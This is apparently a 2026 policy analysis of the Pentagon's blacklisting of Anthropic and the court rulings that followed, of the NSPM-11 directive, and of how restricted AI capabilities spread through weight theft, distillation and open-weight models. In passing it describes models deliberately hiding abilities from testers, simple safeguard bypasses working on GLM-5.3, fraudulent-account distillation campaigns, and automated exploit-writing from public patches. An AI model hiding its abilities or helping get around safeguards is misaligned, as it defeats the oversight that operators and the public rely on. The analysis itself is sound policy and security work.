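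That criticism is a little harsh, because the directive also makes commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting those liberties. But a ban on unlawful surveillance adds little to existing law, whereas the 2024 list named specific acts that an inspector could look for. The directive gave officials 90 days, until 3 September, to write a new governance policy, revise the rules on autonomous weapons and issue a classified annex.

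A president can revoke such a list with one sentence, but the government cannot as easily change a supplier's contract on its own. This partly explains why the Pentagon cared so much about two clauses in Anthropic's contract.

### The demand for all lawful uses

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, while discussing a new deployment on the military's GenAI.mil platform, officials told the company to drop every usage restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

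The word "lawful" allows a good deal in both autonomous weapons and surveillance. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force but does not ban weapons that choose their own targets. American agencies can also buy records of people's movements from data brokers without a warrant. A person can study only a few such records in a day, but a model could combine millions of them. Dario Amodei told officials that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. His objection on weapons was that Claude was not reliable enough for a task in which a mistake could be so grave.

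On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 pm on 27 February to accept the clause. If Anthropic refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk, treating Claude as a danger to national security. Alternatively, Hegseth might treat Claude as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply it without the restrictions.

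Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for heavy users such as the military. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation, and added that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

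### What a supply chain risk is

Congress created this power in 2010 because it feared that foreign-made technology would expose military systems to attack. Section 3252 of Title 10, the law on the armed forces, defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Secretary may exclude a supplier that poses this risk from contracts for such systems. A separate law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, gives the government a similar power. Hegseth used both laws against Anthropic. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, found only one earlier use of either that the government had made public, a 2025 order against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties.

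Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the department's reasons in a four-page memo dated three days after Hegseth's announcement. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also complained that the company had gone to the press, that it wanted an "approval role" in operations, and that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Amodei had already told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

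Anthropic showed in court that it can't reach a deployed model, which undermined the government's main charge. The government then raised a different risk, that Anthropic might supply a subtly altered replacement. Lawfare summarised the concern as undisclosed guardrails that would carry out the company's private view of morality and could endanger troops and civilians.

This worry is less far-fetched than the idea of a remote switch. OpenAI found that it probably could not reliably catch a model that deliberately hid its abilities, so the Pentagon's tests might also miss a hidden restriction. But they might miss one in any supplier's model. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left distrust of the company as its only reason specific to Anthropic. Even that distrust is hard to believe, because on 4 March, two days after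 writing the memo, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts, two answers

Because Hegseth had used two laws, Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | The section 3252 designation, the wider ban on business and the order to all agencies | The designation under the Supply Chain Security Act |
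| Early decision | Suspended the measures on 26 March | Refused to suspend the designation on 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the government, 25 September, by two votes to one |

Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair process. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the statutory definition of a supply chain risk and that Hegseth had no authority to bar contractors from doing unrelated business with it. Her ruling leaves the department free to choose another supplier.

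Judges in Washington deferred much more to the Secretary. In refusing to suspend the designation, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial control of military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, government lawyer Sharon Swingle said the department had skipped milder measures because it had to act quickly. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that the department could have just stopped buying from the company (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, questioned whether the court could second-guess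 Hegseth.

Katsas wrote the September opinion, holding that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority". *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the court as finding "ample support" for the label. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. The two laws define the term differently, which helps explain how the courts could disagree. The Supply Chain Security Act covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", so the government didn't have to call an American company an adversary.

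Dunbar had the better argument on necessity. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help move the department to another supplier, and the memo does not explain why that would not have been enough.

Axios reported that in May the split between the courts barred Anthropic from new defence contracts but let it keep working for other agencies. The September ruling leaves the bar on defence work in place. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending in November. Morse expects the court to agree to it because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*,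 2026).

### The June directive and the companies that accepted

While the cases were under way, Trump turned the department's position into policy for all national security agencies. NSPM-11 requires them to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block, disable, degrade or secretly change an AI system that their staff depend on. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the directive's policies. The rule also covers subcontractors. An agency head can grant a waiver for up to a year but must report it to two White House advisers within 30 days.

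Commentators mostly read this as a rule against suppliers that limit government use. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* and Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) both read it this way. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes officials as determined to prevent more "corporate overreach".

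The text is narrower than that reading. It does not contain the phrase "all lawful uses", and Claude Gov already met its technical requirement, since Anthropic can't disable a deployed model. It is unclear whether a clause forbidding a use counts as a capability to "prevent use". An agency that wants to drop a supplier will probably argue that it does, while one that wants to keep a supplier can argue that a written promise doesn't block any use.

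The demand for reliable supply is reasonable, whatever one thinks of the Anthropic case, because an enemy could try to coerce or infiltrate a company that could switch off a model guiding missile defence. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wants hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI is leaving Americans exposed.

Other suppliers were more willing. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many vendors who had never raised such concerns. On 27 February, hours after the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement. Sam Altman said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force, and that law and department policy already reflected both principles. In an internal memo published by The Information, Amodei dismissed the deal's reported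 "safety layer" as "safety theater".

Amodei is a competitor and wrote in anger, but the two companies' positions do differ. A limit that repeats existing law and policy weakens whenever the government loosens the policy, and NSPM-11 ordered a rewrite of the policy on autonomous weapons. Anthropic's limits would have stayed the same unless the company agreed to change them. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

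### The NSA and Mythos

In April, news reports indicated that the National Security Agency had begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos model. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which had just declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain. The D.C. Circuit had left one of the two designations in force. Anthropic was also briefing senior officials on Mythos and offering national security customers free help.

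Lin treated these dealings as evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage. An agency that did fear it might still study a distrusted supplier's product on an isolated network, or scan code with it, without building it into a weapon. A free trial might also fall outside the designations, which govern procurement. But the reports Lin cited describe deployment rather than study, and the government gave her no evidence to explain the contradiction.

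Since June, agencies have been able to make such exceptions legally through the waiver process. Waivers can cover testing, sharing of threat intelligence and other "mission-critical applications", which is broad enough for most of what the NSA might do with Mythos. The directive does not require an agency to tell the public, or Anthropic's competitors, that it has granted a waiver.

### The school in Minab

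The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February, the day after Hegseth's announcement. American forces used Maven, Palantir's targeting system, which reportedly ran Claude at the time. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI for the strike. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

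These statements are compatible. Software can work as designed and still present an old record of a building, and an officer can approve the target without knowing the record is old. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but about 21 people working around the clock could spend half an hour on each. It matters more whether the reviewers had anything to check the record against.

The public doesn't know whether Claude handled any information about the school, whether anyone relied on its output, who received the warnings, or who approved the strike. Amodei's ignorance is plausible because Anthropic can't read the military's prompts. For the same reason, Anthropic can't investigate what part, if any, Claude played in the deaths. Palantir may know more, but outsiders can't check its denial against the Pentagon's records.

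Anthropic's two limits, on autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans, would probably not have prevented the Minab strike. The strike was not autonomous warfare if a human made the final decision, and it did not involve surveillance of Americans. The 2024 rule on estimating civilian casualties is much more relevant to what seems to have gone wrong. That rule was apparently still formally in effect in February, and Trump rescinded it 14 weeks later.

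### Elected officials or suppliers

The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* bases its case for government control on who answers for a war. It argues that voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off money or summon a general, but neither can dismiss the head of an AI company. It adds that a supplier's power to withhold or put conditions on critical technology can create operational risk even if the supplier never intends sabotage.

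Michael testified that Anthropic's leadership said in December that the department would have to call in real time for an exception to one of the company's limits. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing this, but an officer facing an incoming attack should not have to choose between breaking a contract and waiting for the company to answer the phone.

The two arguments for supplier limits don't deserve equal weight. Anthropic's argument about weapons concerned reliability, where the developer knows things the customer may not. An aircraft maker can state a maximum load without interfering in military command. The military can run its own tests and may reach a different conclusion, but a supplier is entitled to refuse to sell a product for a job it believes the product can't do.

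The surveillance limit is a political judgment. Amodei thinks that watching Americans on that scale would be wrong even where the law allows it, and many others would agree. Congress would normally settle the matter. If every supplier wrote its own rules, an agency's powers would depend on which company won the contract, and a company with worse values than Anthropic's could use the same freedom to support surveillance.

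Elected control weakens, however, when the public can't see what officials are doing. Voters can't punish misuse that stays classified, and "lawful" can mean whatever government lawyers have concluded in a secret opinion. Amodei's refusal at least prompted public debate about autonomous weapons and surveillance before the government had settled both issues privately. That was useful, but only the government can make binding rules, so elected control would be strongest if Congress wrote the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law.

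Neither argument for elected control justifies the blacklisting. If the department wanted a supplier without conditions, it could buy from one, and Hegseth said it had plenty to choose from. Punishing the company that refused also discourages others from reporting weaknesses in their own models, and a military that relies on those models needs to know about them.

### Who could find a breach

The rules for classified use are hard to enforce, whoever writes them. An agency might use a government model in a way that its contract or the law forbids.

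| Who might act | What stands in the way |
|---|---|
| The developer | It can't see prompts, answers or risk scores |
| An outside auditor | NSPM-11 does not provide for one |
| The person affected | They are unlikely to learn of the use, and NSPM-11 creates no rights that they can enforce |
| The public and the press | They can't read the classified annex, and often can't read the contract |
| Congress and inspectors general | They can get classified records but need a reason to look in the right place |

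NSPM-11 requires testing before use and an annual review of each agency's policies, which the agency's own head carries out. Testing can show that a model estimates casualties accurately, but not what an officer later does with the estimate.

An inspector with the right clearance could audit military use without showing developers any secrets. Claude Gov already records a risk score for each prompt, so the inspector could read a sample of high-scoring prompts and check them against the rules. The federally funded research centres that the Federation of American Scientists proposed as model assessors could do this work too. Even a random sample would catch routine abuse. If one prompt in 1,000 broke the rules, an inspector who read 3,000 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. The sample could easily miss a single grave misuse, so the inspector would also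 need the full records of any strike that killed civilians.

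## How restricted capabilities reach excluded users

A restricted capability can reach excluded users when somebody steals the model's weights, trains another model on its answers, or builds an equally capable model and publishes it. Theft can end a developer's lead immediately, while the other two routes take months. An inspector with the right clearance could check how the Pentagon uses Claude Gov, but nobody can check how people use a capability once it is outside every access tier.

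### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the whole model, and may get it before the first trusted partner does. In 2024 the think tank RAND proposed five security levels for model weights, based on which attackers each level should stop.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders |
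| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking services |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Security level 3 might be enough for a model that mainly interests criminals. A Mythos-class model also interests foreign intelligence services. RAND did not think any company could reach level 5 at the time, and expected that a company would need help from national security agencies to do so.

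The size of the weight files helps defenders. A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each (a round number, since developers rarely publish the real one) takes up two terabytes. A thief with a one-gigabit connection could copy it in about four and a half hours. If the machines holding the weights could send out only 10 megabits a second, copying would take more than 18 days, which gives security staff a much better chance of noticing. The thief would then need advanced chips to run the model, so chip controls still help even though some chips are smuggled.

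Outsiders can't tell how often such thefts succeed, because a developer has little reason to announce one and may never notice a quiet copy.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, requires accounts but no break-in to the developer's systems. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, according to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic had caught seven Chinese developers in further campaigns, some of them much larger.

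| Developer | February report | September report | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Not named | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
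| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | |

The seventh developer, SenseTime, bought transcripts from data vendors, who got them from services that passed users' requests to Claude. The September counts total about 190 million exchanges, more than 11 times the February total. These counts overstate how much training material the developers obtained, because Alibaba also used Claude for its own research and Zhipu used it mostly to clean up text it had already copied.

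These counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. It traced the February campaigns through internet addresses and account data, and in some cases other companies had seen the same activity on their own services. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) have since made similar accusations on behalf of the whole industry. They name six Chinese companies that they say have copied Claude, OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok since at least late 2024, and they call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

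Some details in the advisory don't fit together. The agencies say DeepSeek copied models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of copied models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. They report that Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3, which it launched on 16 July. Because of the June export order, Fable 5 had been on sale for only about 18 days by then. Moonshot could have collected data for the last stages of training in that time, but Fable 5 data can't have been the basis of the whole model.

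Access tiers seem to have protected the most restricted models. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public can't use. Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, tried to copy Fable's hacking skills but gave up when the model's safeguards degraded the results. Its employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. One company's safeguards can therefore lead copiers to use its competitors' models. Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, was strong at hacking anyway.

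Distilling a frontier model can also help produce dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject, according to Anthropic's own research. This is a problem for tiering because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model. Someone who collects only Fable's programming and reasoning answers may never trigger the hacking classifier, yet may still acquire some of the hacking ability it is meant to block.

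In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers collect by about 90 to 99%. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly three million exchanges a day. A 90% cut would leave about 300,000 a day, enough to match February's 16 million in under two months. After a 99% cut, it would take about a year and a half. Anthropic can measure the reduction only for campaigns it detects.

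Stronger countermeasures would also affect honest customers. The agencies advise developers to subtly alter the answers their models give suspected distillers. This resembles the hidden weakening of Fable 5, which Anthropic abandoned in June after a backlash. Lawfare expects American efforts against the resellers to have limited effect. It thinks the June export controls would probably have stopped the copying, but only because they kept everyone from using the models.

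### How far open-weight models trail

Several developers of the best open-weight models are on Anthropic's list, so it is hard to say how much of their progress is their own. Anthropic attributes a significant part of it to copying. Nobody has published an estimate of how far behind these developers would be without the copying, but evaluators have measured the gap between open and closed models by finding the closed model that an open one matches and counting the months between their releases.

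The research group Epoch AI lists several such estimates in *Open-weight models*. CAISI, the US government's civilian testing centre, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) run their own tests. AISI published its first public estimate for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch AI's latest is in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

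| Estimate | Open-weight model | Field | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Leading models, on average | General ability | About 3 |
| CAISI (2026), May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | About 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Leading models since January, on average | General ability | 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
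| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

The two estimates from May differ by a factor of two, partly because one averages several models and the other covers only one. The tests also differ. AISI measured a gap of four months on 70 short tasks and just under seven months on a simulated attack on a company network, though it considers the second result weaker evidence. In 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months. Barry's later figure could mean that the gap has widened again since the closed models' big advances in April, or only that Epoch AI's tests are harder to catch up on.

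A tie on one benchmark is much weaker evidence than these comparisons. The Next Web reported that Kimi K3 matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark on the day it launched, but government testers found it significantly weaker at hacking than the newest frontier models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). By Zhipu's own figures, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 narrowly beat Mythos 5 on the hacking benchmark CyberGym, 84.5% to 83.8%, but scored only 54.4% on ExploitBench, another hacking benchmark, against 78.0% for Mythos 5. CyberGym is a poor way to separate the two because the strongest models already score close to its practical maximum.

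### How long the Mythos lead lasted

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can exploit a known flaw. On this combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

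Epoch AI could not tell how much better Mythos Preview was at discovering flaws. After its release, 21 large organisations disclosed serious flaws at a rate 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, so the increase may reflect more searching. The security start-up AISLE claims that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. In curl, which its maintainers had already scanned with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantages in discovery were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter.

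If that is right, restricting the discovery of flaws protects only a small lead over excluded users, and the case for restriction depends on exploits. Anthropic's looser rules for Fable 5.1 are consistent with this.

The lead time for exploits depends on what counts as catching up. Lead times in the table start from 7 April 2026, when the first Glasswing partners got Mythos Preview.

| What counts as catching up | Lead time | Date |
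|---|---|---|
| An open-weight model can build complete attacks, even if less reliably | 4 to 5 months | August 2026 |
| Open models match Mythos Preview's scores after the usual gap | 4 to 7 months | August to November 2026 |
| Open models follow the old trend, so they must also make up the seven months by which Mythos Preview beat it | 11 to 14 months | March to June 2027 |

The third estimate stretches to between seven and 20 months if Epoch AI's full confidence interval replaces its central figure.

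GLM-5.3, which Zhipu released in August, is evidence for the first row. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), by Anthropic researchers, concluded that the model, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete exploits without human help. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of the simulated tests, and none of them worked on Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic has an interest in portraying an unprotected rival as dangerous, but independent work also suggests that it is. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users. The model worked backwards from the fixes to attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A user could have lost files and saved passwords just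 by opening a web page.

Those attacks relied on fixes that Mozilla had already written, which is easier than finding and exploiting an unknown flaw. By Barry's figures, GLM-5.3 roughly matches closed models from January or February, before Mythos Preview. So it can do the same kind of work as Mythos Preview, but it probably succeeds less often and on easier targets. Defenders should still plan around the four to five months in the first row, because an attacker needs only one working exploit.

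### What falling prices do to a lead

Excluded users who can't yet afford a capability may be able to soon. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the $1,000 Firefox attack would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two.

AISI's prices allow a rough check of Epoch AI's rate. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6, released in February, cost $15.17 a task, and GLM-5.2, released in June, cost $6.12. That is a 2.5-fold drop in four months, or about 15-fold a year, which is close to Epoch AI's rate. On the tasks they shared, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, cost $0.28, a 45-fold drop in five months.

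The 13-fold annual price decline is an average of very different cases. In one of Epoch AI's examples, the price of a given score on a science test fell 750-fold in under 18 months, while at the average rate it would have fallen 47-fold. The price also starts to fall only when somebody sells the capability or gives it away, and extrapolation can't predict when that will happen.

Benchmark prices also leave out an attacker's costs other than the model. If $2,000 of the $10,000 goes on people and rented servers, and those costs stay the same, the total falls to about $2,600 after one year and $2,050 after two, not to $59. The price of the model may never have been the main obstacle for a criminal with skilled staff.

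### What a few months are worth

Early access to a restricted model helps defenders only if they fix flaws before attackers get an equivalent. Suppose a company that makes hospital software has 120 serious flaws in its products and can fix 20 a month. With five months of early access, it can fix 100 of them. A competitor with as many flaws, but outside the programme and with no other way to find them, has to wait for an open-weight model. Attackers get that model on the same day, when the competitor has fixed none of its flaws.

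The loss to ordinary customers is easier to see when a whole release is late, as GPT-5.6 was by 13 days. If the delay had cost each of 10 million users a dollar a day, the total would have been $130 million. To offset that, the delay would have had to cut the chance of a $200 billion disaster, which OpenAI would count as severe harm, by 0.065 percentage points, or about one in 1,500.

Nobody knows how much a 13-day delay lowers the chance of a disaster, so the trade-off may be worse than it looks. If defenders fix nothing in those days, the delay mostly postpones the danger. The same calculation would justify almost any delay to almost any product if someone imagined a large enough disaster. The argument is stronger for short delays with a specific repair plan than for delays in general.

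Attackers can also do much of their work with models that aren't restricted. In the hacking cases that Anthropic described in September, attackers used its ordinary Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos. A Russian espionage group used AI for much of its operation against more than 20 organisations. People linked to the ShinyHunters extortion gang went from first access to bulk theft at one software company within hours. These groups relied heavily on phishing, stolen credentials and unpatched systems, so restricting access to exploit-writing would not have stopped most of what they did.

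A delay of a few months helps less in biology because there are no patches to install. Safeguards on open models are also weaker in biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models in its comparison.

### Bought time or lost customers

Supporters of restrictions argue that controls can be useful even if they only delay access. The evidence for this is strongest at the top tier. Nobody appears to have tried to distill Mythos, Zhipu gave up on copying Fable's hacking skills, and Kimi K3 was well behind on hacking even though it matched American models on a general benchmark. Open models also trail by six to seven months on Epoch AI's hacking index, compared with four months on its general index. The larger hacking gap is consistent with restrictions making hacking skills harder to copy. But Epoch AI measured the two gaps five months apart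 with different tests, and CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was further behind in general ability than in hacking.

Critics argue that controls drive customers to suppliers who have none. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, wrote when Kimi K3 came out that "the rest of the world won't play by our rules". Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks behind Anthropic's commercial success. Defenders use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's systems breached it. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that the same tools can protect millions of others. A critic, Papadatos, replies that hospitals can't change tactics in a week, as ransomware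 gangs can.

The evidence that restrictions caused customers to switch is weaker. Use of Chinese open models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, surged in June while Fable 5 was offline. Axios linked the surge to customers trying to cut costs, which is plausible given AISI's prices. GLM-5.2 was also new, and Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that it was drawing praise in Silicon Valley for matching Opus 4.8 on agent tasks. Because the price difference, the new model and the suspension coincided, total usage can't show which one led customers to switch.

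Anthropic could learn more from its own records. It knows which customers were using Fable 5 before the suspension on 12 June and how many of them returned after 1 July. If customers who had depended on Fable 5 left at a much higher rate than those who had used only Opus, the suspension probably drove them away. If both groups left at the same rate, price is the more likely reason.
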